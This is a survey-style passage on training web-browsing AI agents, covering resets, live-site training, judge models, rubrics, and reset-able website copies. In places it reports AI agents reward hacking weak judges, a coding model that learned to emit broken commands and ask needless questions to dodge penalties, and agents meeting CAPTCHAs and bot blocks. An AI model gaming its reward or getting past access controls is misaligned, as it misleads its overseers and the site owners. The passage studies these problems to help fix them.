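When a simulated robot had to push a puck, this method matched ordinary training while using half as many manual resets. Returning to the start mattered even when no mistake was permanent. In another task, a robot trained without resets had to catch a ball in a cup. Once the ball was in, the robot earned full reward by keeping it there, so it never learned to catch the ball when it started below the cup.

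The method works only if the environment can be returned to an earlier state. Sharma and colleagues point out that a robot arm needs outside help once it pushes an object out of its own reach. Even outside help can't undo a sent message, so a second policy trained on an email account would learn to stop the agent from pressing "send".

Resets still matter for modern robots. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained two large pretrained models to move objects around a simulated table. Both reached a 65% success rate when the researchers reset the table before every task. With one reset every 32 tasks, they reached 0% and 2%. Objects gradually spread out and left the arm's reach, after which every attempt failed. Training one of the models to put objects back didn't help. A simple program that checked the table after each task and reset it only if an object was out of reach raised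 that model's success rate from 14% to 64%.

A robot can also train without restoring the starting state if its next task can begin from whatever state the last one left. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an AI model looks at the table and picks a feasible task from a fixed list, favouring tasks the robot often fails. If a cube is already in the bowl, for example, the robot can practise taking it out. Success across eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one run, the robot made 456 attempts in six hours, and a person had to step in 30 times, or about once every 15 attempts.

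Researchers who train agents on live websites also make up for the lack of a reset by choosing tasks that hardly change the site, so that one attempt does not interfere with the next.

### WebGym: many sites, few repeats

Bai and colleagues combined ten existing task sets and had a language model split some of the harder tasks into easier ones. The resulting training set, WebGym, has 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites. Typical tasks are finding the date of the next Baden Marathon and looking up how much food a pet-food company recommends for a 5 kg cat.

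Training raised the success rate of a model with 8 billion parameters from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 test tasks, each from a different website that was absent from the training set. The model must therefore have learned skills that carry over between sites, rather than the layout of particular pages.

The training method is simpler than the group-relative kind. It makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and ignores failed attempts. It never compares attempts at the same task, so those attempts don't need to start from the same state. The agent also rarely repeated a task. In one experiment, it made 36,000 attempts with about 150,000 tasks to draw from.

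However, an agent trained this way learns nothing from its failures. When Yang and colleagues tried a similar method in their own live training, the agent's success rate on test tasks fell below 30%, while group-relative training raised it above 50%. They had only about 2,200 tasks, so their agent saw the same ones many times. Bai and colleagues noticed a milder decline when they favoured hard tasks, which were repeated more often because there were fewer of them. Learning only from successes may therefore need a steady supply of new tasks, although neither team tested this directly.

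Variety helped in another experiment too. When Bai and colleagues removed half the subject areas, the agent's best score fell from 34.5% to 31.0%. The largest single gain, however, came from allowing fewer steps per attempt, which raised the best score from 38.2% to 42.9%, perhaps because it favoured attempts that went straight to the goal.

Bai and colleagues also measured how quickly their system could collect attempts. With 24 graphics processors and 128 ordinary ones, it completed 1,800 attempts in 30 minutes, at an average of 13.2 steps each. This gives a rough idea of the traffic that live training creates:

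1. The agents took 1,800 × 13.2 = 23,760 steps in 1,800 seconds, or about 13 actions a second.
2. About half of WebGym's tasks are on just 20 websites. If the trainer draws tasks evenly, those sites together receive between six and seven actions a second, or about 20 a minute each.
3. The other half are spread over more than 127,000 websites, each of which receives one action about every five hours.

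The speed test involved no training, and a real run would also pause while the model updates. An action is not the same as a page load, since some clicks load nothing and others load a page with dozens of images and scripts. Still, the load on most sites would be negligible. Twenty actions a minute wouldn't strain a large site either, but a steady stream of them from one data centre could easily look like bot traffic.

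Sites blocked the agent more often as training continued. Bai and colleagues used a language model to recognise blocks and kept a list of sites to avoid. They also instructed the agent never to attempt a CAPTCHA and to look instead for another website where it could finish the task. This reduces the risk of teaching the agent to evade access controls, but it also shifts more and more of the agent's practice to sites that don't block automated visitors.

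### OpenWebRL: repeated attempts on live sites

The run by Yang and colleagues is a stronger challenge to the idea that training needs a reset, because it used group-relative training, which compares several attempts at the same task. They started with a model of only 4 billion parameters and tested it on Online-Mind2Web's 300 live-web tasks:

| Stage | Practice material | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
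| Original model | None | 32.0% |
| After imitation | 412 recordings from 70 websites | 47.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | About 54,000 attempts, drawn from 2,200 tasks | 67.0% |

The main training run took about 300 hours of computing on Nvidia's B200 processors. The 20-point gain on 300 tasks is far too large to be chance. The recordings came from a model with 235 billion parameters, which scored 63.7% on the same test, so the small model at least matched it.

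Practice also seems to have worked better than training on a much larger collection of recordings. MolmoWeb-8B, an open model trained on more than 278,000 recorded attempts, scored 35.3%. The comparison is rough because the two agents started from different models and the live sites may have changed between the tests.

Yang and colleagues removed training tasks that overlapped with the test, but they don't describe removing the test's websites, so WebGym is better evidence that agents can learn to use unfamiliar sites.

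Much of the engineering went into keeping the sites' problems from distorting the scores. Each attempt ran in its own isolated browser, so a crash or an old cookie couldn't affect the next one. If a page failed to open, the system tried again several times. It also recorded why each attempt ended, so the researchers could separate the agent's mistakes from network failures. The system could exclude attempts from training when its own infrastructure had failed, and it could blacklist a website for the rest of the run after repeated connection problems.

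The agent made five attempts at each task, and as a last safeguard, the system discarded any group of five attempts that all got the same score. It kept collecting until it had 48 groups with mixed scores. If a website was down or blocked all five attempts, they all failed, so the system discarded the group. When the researchers switched this rule off, training became less stable.

Under this rule, the system discarded 38% of the 54,000 attempts it collected if that total includes 50 later rounds with a higher step limit, and 60% if it does not. The 90 rounds of main training used 90 × 48 × 5 = 21,600 attempts, and the later rounds would have used another 12,000 at the same group size.

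The rule also works only for sites that treat all attempts alike. If a site blocks 40% of attempts at random, all five attempts in a group would be blocked only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), but 92% of groups would contain at least one blocked attempt. A page with a CAPTCHA loads normally, so the system may not register a technical failure and may instead count the block as the agent's failure.

To find out what still went wrong, Yang and colleagues examined 100 failed test attempts by several versions of the agent:

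| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The page didn't load, access was restricted or a CAPTCHA appeared | 51% |
| The agent reasoned badly, lacked knowledge or forgot a requirement | 27% |
| The agent misread the page or clicked in the wrong place | 13% |
| The task was unclear or the judge was wrong | 9% |

About half of the failures therefore had little to do with the agent's ability. This fits *WebHarbor*'s finding that bot detection blocked about 38% of tasks on the same test, although that figure is a share of tasks rather than of failures. The agent made these attempts without a hosted browser. The researchers obtained the published score of 67.0% using a hosted browser from the company Browser Use, which also solves CAPTCHAs.

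After 80 rounds of training, the agent mentioned blocks such as CAPTCHAs or refused access in 23.7% of its steps, up from 14.2% at the start. Over the same period, its average attempt shortened from 14.0 steps to 8.9. The agent may have become better at recognising a dead end, but these figures don't show whether it then gave up, tried another site or looked for a way past the block.

### Judging success without the site's records

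Neither team could look in a website's database, so both relied mostly on judge models, which decide from screenshots and text whether an attempt succeeded. The judge in Yang and colleagues' system receives the task, the agent's answer, three recent screenshots and a list of the agent's actions.

In one attempt, the agent had to find the closest dentist to zip code 98011 with a five-star rating. It filtered the results correctly and named a dentist 0.2 miles away. The answer looked right, but the screenshots showed the website was searching around the town of Quincy instead of 98011. The judge compared the answer with the screenshots and marked the attempt as a failure.

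The main judge was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which assessed 43,200 attempts in a typical run for about $545. To save money, the researchers trained a smaller judge to reproduce its verdicts. Their verdicts matched on 89.8% of 500 new attempts, and agents trained with the two judges averaged 68.3% and 68.4% on three tests.

A small model without this extra training was a poor judge. With this judge, the agent earned higher scores during training than with the other judges, but succeeded much less often on test tasks. It had learned to earn high scores without doing the task, a problem known as reward hacking.

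A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a cautious method finds the right answer 40% of the time and otherwise admits that it found nothing. A bluffing method is right only 20% of the time but always gives a confident answer. Both judges in this example recognise every correct answer and fail every admission of defeat:

| Method | Really succeeds | Passed by a judge fooled by half of wrong answers | Passed by a judge fooled by a tenth of wrong answers |
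|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Bluffing | 20% | 60% | 28% |

With the weak judge, training would reward bluffing, and more attempts would reinforce it. Errors unrelated to the agent's behaviour are less harmful because they mostly add noise. This may be why the trained judge worked well despite disagreeing with GPT-4.1 on a tenth of attempts.

GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes, so a verdict that agrees with it can still be wrong. On AgentRewardBench, a separate collection of 1,302 attempts by other agents, only 72.8% of the attempts that the trained judge passed were real successes. Yang and colleagues consider this a pessimistic estimate because those recordings lacked some of the information that their judge normally receives.

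Bai and colleagues made judging stricter with rubrics, which list everything an answer must contain. One task asked which foods a diet called Whole30 excludes and why it excludes each of them. The agent listed the foods but gave only general reasons. A human assessor failed this answer. The judge passed it without a rubric but failed it with one, because the answer didn't give a reason for each food.

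The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with human ones on 80 attempts. With rubrics, GPT-4o passed fewer failures but rejected more real successes. That suits their training method, which ignores attempts the judge rejects, so rejecting a success only wastes an attempt. Passing a failure is worse because it teaches the agent to repeat its mistake.

### Rubrics built from many attempts

A rubric can also be wrong, especially if its author doesn't know the correct answer. Yue explains in *How we Made Scalable Long-Horizon RL Environments for Browser Use* how Browser Use tries to solve this. The company builds training tasks from requests people sent to its browser agents, and most of the work is deciding which ones to keep.

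Browser Use removes requests that are too vague, too easy or impossible. It also removes those that require destructive or irreversible actions, such as buying something or submitting a form, because nobody can repeat them on every run. Staff labelled 900 requests by hand to train an AI model to do this filtering, and its decisions matched theirs on 81% of new requests.

The filter accepted about 13% of the requests. Of those, 7% dropped out because of personal data, although the company could often keep a task by replacing the real details with an invented person's. Test runs then showed that just over 40% of the remaining tasks were possible and difficult enough. Together, these steps keep about one request in twenty (0.13 × 0.93 × 0.4).

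At first a judge read one attempt at a time and updated the rubric after each. This never settled down. If an agent wrongly reported that a page had seven listings, the judge could record seven as a fact, and later agents that counted correctly would lose marks. After nine rounds, the judge was still changing the rubrics of hard tasks 59% of the time. Browser Use therefore switched to comparing many attempts at once:

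1. Nine AI models attempt each task twice, which gives 18 attempts.
2. An AI agent searches these attempts for possible answers, common mistakes and disagreements.
3. It opens the live website, checks the facts it wants to use and records the date of each check.
4. It writes a rubric of small, separate requirements, each worth a number of points.
5. A grader marks each requirement and cites the step that contains the evidence, and ordinary code adds up the points. If the grader finds that an agent invented something, the score is zero.
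6. The grader marks the same attempts again. If its verdict on a requirement changes, the agent rewrites that requirement, up to three times.

A grader can be useful even if it can't do the task, because it can compare many attempts and find where they differ. But all nine models might miss the same thing, and comparison wouldn't reveal it. Repeated marking measures only consistency, since a rubric with a wrong answer could produce the same wrong score every time.

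If a fact has a recorded date, the trainer knows how old it is, but somebody has to check that it's still true before a later run. Browser Use removes tasks whose answers change very quickly or depend on future events. This makes the scores more reliable but excludes many everyday questions, such as which flight is cheapest today.

Yue describes how Browser Use builds and grades its tasks but does not describe an agent that improved by practising on them, so there is less evidence for this method than for the two training runs. Yue argues that copies leave out what makes the live web difficult, but Browser Use has a commercial interest in live training because it sells hosted browsers and owns the right to sell the requests it collects.

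### What the agents did not practise

The two training runs show that agents can learn to search and read on live websites without a reset. Different starting conditions add noise to group-relative training, but evidently not enough to prevent large gains on these tasks. In the Lisbon booking, these skills would be enough for every step up to choosing a room.

Some of the tasks also changed a site's records slightly. In one example, Yang and colleagues' agent had to find the cheapest black leather sofa with at least three seats and four stars, and add it to the shopping cart. A guest's cart usually belongs to one browser session, so the trainer can in effect reset this action from outside by opening a new browser, which starts with an empty cart.

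The runs don't show whether agents can learn on live websites to act in logged-in accounts, where they would pay for the sofa, message its seller or change a delivery address. The methods that worked for reading would be less suitable there. Retrying after an error is harmless when a page fails to load, but retrying a payment could place a second order. Discarding a group of attempts removes them from the training data but doesn't cancel the five bookings they made. A judge model might also miss a duplicate charge that appears only in the shop's records.

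Yang and colleagues say that mistakes over a long task are especially concerning when an agent makes purchases or submits forms, and they recommend human confirmation. Other developers avoid training on live sites entirely. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes an agent that learns desktop and web tasks in isolated workspaces. The trainer prepares these workspaces along with a program that checks the result.

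### Learning from real customers

Sessions with real customers would give agents practice with write actions without unwanted orders, and websites would have less reason to object to them.

The closest documented case is Composer, a coding model from Cursor, the company whose agent deleted PocketOS's database. Cursor trains Composer partly on sessions with real users and can produce a new version every five hours. It argues that the user is much harder to simulate than the computer. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

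Those improvements are modest, and the agent also found ways to cheat. It learned to produce broken commands to avoid a penalty, and to ask unnecessary questions instead of making edits that might score badly. If a developer counts only wrong purchases as failures, a shopping agent could similarly keep asking for details until the customer gives up.

Bookings would be harder to learn from than code. A programmer can often inspect an edit and reject it before it does damage, while a customer may not notice a wrong date until they arrive at the hotel. The developer would have to rely on indirect signs of failure, such as a cancellation, a complaint or a second booking made by hand. Any of these could also happen because the customer's plans changed.

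The agent also gets only one attempt at each request, because a customer doesn't want eight bookings. The trainer therefore can't average the results of several attempts. It could instead compare the result with those of similar requests, or train a second network to predict how well the agent should do. But two customers who both want "a nice room in Lisbon" may have different budgets and tastes, which makes comparisons less reliable.

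The agent also has less freedom to experiment, because its mistakes affect the customer. *When and What to Teach* (2026) studies web agents that are already in use, where every first attempt matters and help from a stronger model costs money. The trainer therefore has to choose which attempts to correct and which steps to train on.

Asking the user for approval limits the damage an agent can do on a live website. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a browser agent that leaves the user in control when an action would commit a change or cost money. Once the user approves, the agent can see the confirmation page and learn what to do next. If the user first corrects an error, such as a wrong date, the trainer also gets an example of a mistake and how to fix it.

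Companies with many customers could collect such examples quickly. Browser Use received several hundred million requests, compared with the 54,000 attempts in Yang and colleagues' run. But the requests contain personal information, and customers would have to agree to its use. The sessions would also contain relatively few of the difficult tasks that an agent learns most from.

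## Building copies of websites that can be reset

On a copy of a booking site, an agent can book the same room eight times, because no hotel receives the bookings and the trainer can make the room available again after each attempt. Researchers make such copies by recording a real site's responses and playing them back, by rebuilding the site as working software with its own database, or by having a language model predict the next page.

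### Playing back recorded traffic

When a browser opens a page, it sends the site many requests for text, pictures and search results. A recorded copy stores these requests with the site's responses. *WEBLICA* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), an Apple project, collected 15,600 practice tasks this way.

The hard part is recognising a request when it comes again. Suppose software recorded a search for the Lisbon room, and an agent repeats the search during training:

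| Part of the request | In the recording | During training | Must it match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Lisbon | Lisbon | Yes |
| Dates | 12 to 15 March | 12 to 15 March | Yes |
| Guests | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Time of the request | 10:04:31 | 16:22:07 | No |
| Session token, a code for this visit | a81f | 7c20 | No |

A program that looked for an identical request would find nothing, because the last two values change on every visit. Kar and colleagues remove such values before comparing requests, and they automated the search for them:

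1. An AI agent does a task on the live site while software records all the traffic.
2. The software plays the recording back and lists every request that has no matching response.
3. It compares each of these with the most similar recorded request to find the values that changed.
4. The system uses these differences to write matching rules for that site. It also makes up replies to requests that don't affect the task, such as those that collect visitor statistics.
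5. The researchers test the rules with the internet disconnected, and keep a recording only if an agent can complete the task offline.

Resetting a recorded copy is simple because playing a recording doesn't change it. Menus and calendars often still work, since they run on scripts that the page has already loaded.

But as in Kamiński and colleagues' tests, the copy has no stored response to a request that nobody recorded, such as a search for three guests instead of two. Weblica tries progressively looser matches when the first one fails, which can hide this problem without solving it. If a loose match ignored the number of guests, the agent would see the results for two and never notice its mistake.

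Write actions, which change a site's data, are harder still to reproduce from a recording. A real site checks its database before it confirms a booking, and a recording has no database. It can play back a recorded confirmation page, but it can't show the new booking in the customer's account or let the agent cancel it unless those steps were recorded too.

### Why Apple added generated websites

Kar and colleagues had the coding agent Claude Code write about 2,800 small websites where agents could practise tasks that change something. They first had one model attempt the tasks in Online-Mind2Web and a second model list the skills involved, then sorted these skills into 144 groups, such as choosing dates and filling in forms. The instructions for each website combined a skill with one of 1,160 subjects, such as banking or yoga studios, and one of 961 visual styles. Without the subjects and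 styles, the websites looked much the same.

These sites have no server and store data such as the contents of a shopping cart in the browser, so clearing the browser's storage resets them. An agent can practise editing a profile, but if it sent a message to a hotel, there would be no hotel inbox to receive it.

Kar and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each type of site separately and tested it on live websites:

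| Live test | Before training | Recorded sites only | Generated sites only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 28.6% | 35.3% | 39.2% |
| WebTailBench, a set of less common tasks | 21.8% | 30.2% | 33.5% |
| DeepShop, a set of shopping tasks | 24.1% | 35.8% | 34.2% |

Invented websites therefore worked at least as well as recordings of real ones. A likely reason is that an agent learns by trying different routes, and a recording supports few of them. The difference on DeepShop was about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The invented sites also had an advantage on Online-Mind2Web, because the researchers took their list of skills from its tasks. Mixing invented and recorded sites gave no further improvement in the team's first attempts.

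The copies account for only part of these gains, because training started with imitation of 51,700 successful attempts. The final score of 39.2% is far below the 67.0% that Yang and colleagues' smaller model reached on the same test after training on live sites. However, the two projects differ in too many other ways to tell whether copies or live sites were better for training.

Apple has since used both types of site again. In *MintAct*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to operate phones, desktop programs and websites, using Weblica's sites for the web training. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 39.1% on Online-Mind2Web, almost the same as the web specialist.

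### Rebuilding a site with its own database

A rebuilt copy is a working website that stores what its visitors do. *Agent World Model* (2026) divides such an environment into three parts. The database defines its state, the interface determines what the agent can see and do, and a verifier provides the reward.

To build a small hotel site, for example, a trainer would write its pages and fill its database with invented hotels, customers and bookings, which programmers call seeding. The trainer then saves this database as the starting point. Suppose the task is to book room 12 for a customer called Ana:

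| Record | Saved start | After a correct attempt | After a faulty attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 12, 12 to 15 March | Free | Booked | Booked |
| Ana's bookings | None | One, for 2 guests | One, for 1 guest |
| Ana's saved address | Rua Augusta 8 | Rua Augusta 8 | Missing |
| Ana's last login | 1 March | 2 March | 2 March |

The verifier compares the database before and after the attempt. It requires exactly one new booking, with the right room, dates and number of guests, and no unwanted changes elsewhere. The faulty attempt fails for two reasons, even if its last screenshot shows a normal confirmation page. The verifier also has to ignore harmless changes, such as an updated login date, or it would fail every attempt. To reset the site, the trainer replaces the changed database with the saved one.

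Chae and colleagues automated this work with a system called VeriEnv. A coding agent receives screenshots of a real website and writes the pages, the database and a reset script. It then tests the new site in a browser and repairs the faults it finds. It also writes a small programming library that lets checking programs, but not the agent in training, access the database directly.

A language model then writes tasks and a program to check each one. One task is to find the first apartment in Columbus, Ohio, when the listings are sorted by price. Its checking program runs the same search through the library to confirm that the task is possible and get the correct answer.

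The researchers built 149 sites with 7,400 tasks. Each site took an average of 83.5 minutes and $3.60 to build. The sites were cheap but had many faults. In an analysis of 136 sites, 39 had failed, most often because the setup was incomplete. Four graduate students then checked a sample of the finished sites and tasks. About 90% of the functions they tried worked, although search worked only 81% of the time. The students could complete 90% of the tasks, but the checking programs were correct for only 76%.

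Most of the wrong verdicts came from imperfect resets. The database contained randomly generated data, and the reset didn't preserve the random seed, the number that determines which data the generator produces. After a reset, a different apartment could therefore be the cheapest, while the checking program still graded against the old answer. Chae and colleagues found they could detect and fix such errors by running the checking programs again.

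Two small models learned by imitating successful attempts generated on the copies, not by reinforcement learning. On 220 live Online-Mind2Web tasks that sites didn't block, Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 13.2% to 20.5% and Llama-3.2-3B's from 11.4% to 24.5%. Training on an existing collection of recordings helped Llama almost as much, raising it to 24.1%, but made Qwen slightly worse.

### WebHarbor: copies that people checked

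*WebHarbor* put much more human work into each site. Over about five months, 57 contributors built 153 website copies with 3,518 tasks. Nobody can rebuild all of Amazon, so the contributors built only as much of each site as its tasks needed. If a task involves returning a pair of shoes, the copy needs an order history, a returns page and several similar orders, but not Amazon's whole catalogue.

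A coding agent explores the real site and writes a first version of the copy, with a database and local images. It attempts each task until it reaches something missing, such as a page that doesn't exist or a form that doesn't save its data. It adds the missing part, resets the copy and repeats the task from the beginning. The builders also add near misses, such as products that meet all but one of a task's requirements, so that an agent can't succeed by picking the only plausible item.

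In a pilot where coding agents built 26 sites alone, 13 had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing. Human reviewers therefore compared each copy with the original and carried out every task. Each site went through two or three rounds of review, each taking one to two hours. For all 153 sites, that amounts to about 300 to 900 hours, not counting the time people spent guiding the coding agents.

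The finished copies have 37 types of page and about 1,300 images on average. Searching for information still makes up 65% of the tasks, but 36% of all tasks change stored records and 32% require the agent to log in. Training on live websites mostly leaves out both of these kinds of task. Resetting a copy takes about seven seconds.

The project then ran the closest available comparison between training on copies and training on live sites. It started from the same 4-billion-parameter model that Yang and colleagues had trained by imitation, and used their reinforcement learning method and their way of connecting the model to a browser. The main difference was that the agent practised on WebHarbor's copies:

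| Test | What decides success | After imitation only | After live training | After WebHarbor training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, live sites | Judge model | 60.2% | 74.1% | 81.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web, live sites | Judge model | 47.0% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| WebArena, other researchers' practice sites | Program | 26.1% | 20.4% | 28.8% |
| WebArena without automatic login | Program | 21.2% | 16.8% | 26.1% |
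| WebHarbor's own test | Database and answer check | 29.1% | 19.7% | 30.0% |
| WebHarbor's own test | Judge model | 35.5% | 25.7% | 41.5% |

In the first two rows, practice on copies improved the agent's results on real websites. WebHarbor kept all 15 WebVoyager sites out of its training, so the agent can't have memorised their layouts. For Online-Mind2Web, it removed the benchmark's tasks but trained on copies of many of the benchmark's sites.

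These two rows don't prove that copies are better than live sites, because the new agent's scores exclude attempts that sites blocked, while the other scores come from Yang and colleagues' earlier tests. Only 139 of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks gave valid results for all three agents. On the 128 of these that asked for information, training on copies added 15.1 points to the imitation model's score, less than the 23.4 points in the table but still a large improvement.

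The other rows include many tasks that require a login or change records. Live training left the agent worse at these tests than imitation alone did, perhaps because its practice tasks were nearly all about finding information. Training on copies avoided this decline, but when a program checked the results, this training added little beyond imitation. The gain was 2.7 points on WebArena, or about six of 226 tasks, and 0.9 points on WebHarbor's own test, or about three of 306. The WebArena gain rose to 4.9 points when agents had to log in themselves.

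On WebHarbor's own test, the agent's score rose 6.0 points when graded by the judge model and 0.9 points when graded by the database checks. This may be because the project used GPT-4.1 as the judge during training, to match the live run, and used its database checks only for testing. The agent may have learned to give answers that the judge model accepts without always making the right changes. The database checks could also be too strict, because a checker can reject a valid solution its author didn't expect. Either way, the experiment tested the copies' content and resets but not a reward based on the site's own records, which may be the copies' greatest advantage.

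### More tasks from each copy

Once a copy exists, a trainer can create many tasks by changing its data. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built copies of 94 web applications, added 16 desktop programs and generated 32,112 tasks for them. The same email program can start with an empty inbox, a few messages about a deadline or hundreds of unread ones. Each attempt has its own data, which lets many agents use one application at once. The scoring program receives a list of everything that changed.

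When the same coding agent creates a task's finished state and the checker, the checker tends to test whether somebody followed the same steps, not whether the task is done. CUA-Gym therefore has a second agent write the checker. This agent sees the task and the states before and after, but not the first agent's code.

Training on this practice material did use checks of the application's state as the reward. A 35-billion-parameter model improved from 54.5% to 62.1% on a test of desktop tasks, and from 40.8% to 44.5% on WebArena. Increasing the number of practice applications from 10 to 80 produced gains that more attempts on the same applications could not.

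*Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes WildAWM, which copies a whole personal computer, including 15 of WebHarbor's sites. A language model invents a person and simulates several days of their work, leaving behind messages, files and orders. In one of the 341 tasks, the agent has to find a client's approval in a chat, compare surge protectors using three files, put the best one in a shopping cart, write a note and message a colleague. Two of the products have identical specifications, so the agent has to choose between them by their photos.

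Every program runs in the same environment, so the trainer can restore them all together. A company can't easily do this when its email and accounts are with different suppliers. The system keeps a starting state only if building it twice gives the same result. It also rejects any task whose checker passes before the agent has done anything.

Demonstrations produced from the tasks raised a small model's average score on four tests from 22.3% to 31.9%. Removing either of two checks eliminated most of that gain. The model reached only 24.1% without the rule that a task must start unsolved, and 22.6% without the requirement that the checker agree with two AI judges. Reinforcement learning on the complete set of tasks raised a larger model's score on Online-Mind2Web from 69.6% to 80.8%. These agents could also write code, so their scores aren't comparable with WebHarbor's.

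### Letting a language model predict the next page

The third kind of copy uses a language model in place of a website. The model receives a text version of the current page and the agent's action, then writes the next page. It can invent the content, including hotels and prices. If the agent clicks on a hotel in Lisbon, the model might write a page with a description, a price of €95 and a "book" button. If the agent presses the button, the model writes a confirmation page.

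Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained such a simulator for DreamGym, a system developed at Meta and described in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*. The simulator receives the task, everything that has happened so far and some similar steps from earlier attempts. It reasons about the agent's action before writing the next page, and also decides whether the agent has succeeded. Chen and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't need a perfect imitation of the web, as long as its practice is varied and its actions have sensible consequences.

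Their results support this up to a point. They trained three small models with group-relative training and tested them on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks. The models solved 9.1 to 13.3% of the tasks after practising only in the simulator, compared with 6.1 to 7.3% when they practised in the actual test environment instead. The difference is only five to eleven tasks, and all the scores are low. The paper's text mentions success rates above 30%, but its results table doesn't support that figure.

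On WebShop, a simulated shop where ordinary reinforcement learning already worked well, models scored about the same whether they practised only in the simulator (59 to 68%) or only in the shop (62 to 66%). Models that practised in the simulator first and then in the shop did best, reaching 70 to 75% with 5,000 steps in the shop, while the shop-only models took 80,000.

The simulator learned from recordings of real attempts, so someone still has to collect them. Xiao, Tu and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) trained the simulator in *WebWorld* on more than a million recordings from the open web. After imitating 8,000 attempts generated with this simulator, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 9.8% to 20.7% on WebArena, and a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 15.1% to 24.3%.

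### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator can show results that the real website would not produce. Xiao and colleagues report that their simulator produces "overly optimistic outcomes that cater to the agent's action". Suppose an agent presses "confirm" without entering a phone number. The real site would reject the form, but a simulator with this bias might show a confirmation page and count the attempt as a success. Training would then teach the agent to skip the phone number.

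Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaWeb*, measured how often their simulator was wrong. It predicted small changes within a page correctly 97% of the time. Actions that led to a completely different page made up about 36% of the total, and the simulator got about 12% of those entirely wrong. If such errors occur independently, they add up quickly:

1. The chance of a completely wrong page is 0.36 × 0.12 = 4.3% per step.
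2. Over five steps, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.957⁵, or about 20%.
3. Over the twenty steps of the Lisbon booking, it is 1 − 0.957²⁰, or about 58%.

In training, agents learned most from simulated attempts of four or five steps, and longer attempts made them worse. Ding and colleagues therefore started many attempts from the middle of a real recording, so that the agent could practise the later steps of a task without first working through all the earlier ones in simulation.

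Even with short attempts, agents that trained only in the simulator did worse than the model they started from, which had learned by imitation. Adding about 40% real recordings fixed this. The final agent, which trained on an equal mix of simulated and real data, scored 31.0% on WebArena, compared with 15.8% for its starting model. On live WebVoyager sites it averaged 35.4%, compared with about 28.5%. When the simulator was a general language model not trained for the job, the live score was 28.6%, so the simulated practice gave almost no benefit.

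Chen and colleagues, by contrast, succeeded with simulated practice alone. Their agents started from general models instead of ones that had already learned to use websites, so they had less skill to lose. Their system, DreamGym, also gives its simulator more context. Removing the simulator's reasoning lowered the agents' success on WebArena from 13.3% to 7.3%.

### Comparing the three kinds

| | Recorded traffic | Rebuilt site | Predicted pages |
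|---|---|---|---|
| **Exactness of reset** | Exact, since playback changes nothing | Exact if the reset restores all data and random seeds | Same first page, but the same action can lead to different results |
| **Write actions** | Only those in the recording, with no lasting effect | Yes, and the changes stay until the reset | The simulator can describe them, but no database keeps them |
| **Checking success** | Judge model | Comparison of records | Usually a model's opinion |
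| **Variety** | 15,600 tasks in Weblica | 149 sites in VeriEnv, 153 in WebHarbor | Any site the simulator can imagine |
| **Labour** | One recorded session per task, with automatic rules | From $3.60 per site to several hours of human review | No sites to build, but up to a million recordings to collect |

For tasks that only involve reading, a recording gives the agent real pages at little cost. Predicted pages are useful for cheap early practice before the agent moves to somewhere more reliable. Only a rebuilt site works for the full Lisbon booking, because the agent has to change a record, see the change on a later page and be scored on what the database contains.

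A rebuilt site reliably matches the original only in the functions that somebody built and checked. An agent trained on an unfinished copy may learn little about the original, even if the copy resets perfectly.

### Copying other people's websites

Copying a website can also raise legal objections, because its text, pictures and code may be under copyright and its name and logo may be trademarks. *WebHarbor* acknowledges that others may hold rights in the designs, trademarks and images it uses. Its builders downloaded some images from the original sites and replaced others with similar public ones. They say the copies are for research, not commercial imitation, and ask anyone who reuses them to respect the licences.

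Chae and colleagues also warn that recreating a website could raise concerns about intellectual property and terms of service. They recommend copying only sites whose owners have given permission, or using templates made in-house. A developer who followed this advice strictly might need 150 agreements to copy 150 commercial sites, which is also one of the difficulties of live training.

The risk probably differs between the three kinds. A recording stores a site's own text and images, so it copies the most protected material. A rebuilt site can use invented products, new pictures and a different name while keeping the calendar and the order of the steps, which the agent needs to practise. A simulator doesn't have to store any particular site, but training it requires pages collected from real sites. Weblica's generated sites avoid most of these objections because they don't imitate a particular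 company. In Apple's tests, they prepared agents for live websites at least as well as the recordings did.

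## What copies leave out, and what that costs on real sites

No copy reproduces everything about the original site, so the copy's builder has to decide which parts an agent needs. A copy can look wrong, or look right but not work. It is harder to notice when each page works but the copy misses how one step of a task affects the next.

### Likeness, behaviour and depth

Visual likeness is how closely a copy's pages resemble the real ones. *WebHarbor* includes a picture of another project's Amazon copy, which has the shop's layout but generic scenery in place of product photos. An agent could practise clicking on that page, but not choosing shoes by their photos.

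Working behaviour means the controls do what they appear to do. A calendar that highlights 12 March but saves 1 March lacks it.

Depth, in its narrow sense, means that an early choice limits later ones. If an agent books the non-refundable rate in Lisbon, the site should refuse a refund. If it searches for a room for three guests, rooms for two should disappear from the results. A shallow copy might accept any number of guests in any room, even though every button works.

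Pandya and colleagues use a broader definition. They call a copy deep if an agent can complete every task the copy is meant to teach, from start to finish through the screen, and each task leaves a result in the database that a program can check. Depth therefore depends on the tasks. A copy of a bank doesn't need mortgage pages if no task involves a mortgage, but a copy of a booking site is shallow if nobody can set the number of guests, however many pages it has. Permissions and error messages also have to follow the logic of the real product, and a message from one user to another has to reach the recipient's inbox.

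This makes deep copies hard to build. The researchers' lodging site, EchoStay, has about 87 page addresses and 23 database tables, and successful recorded attempts average nearly 34 actions.

### What is usually missing

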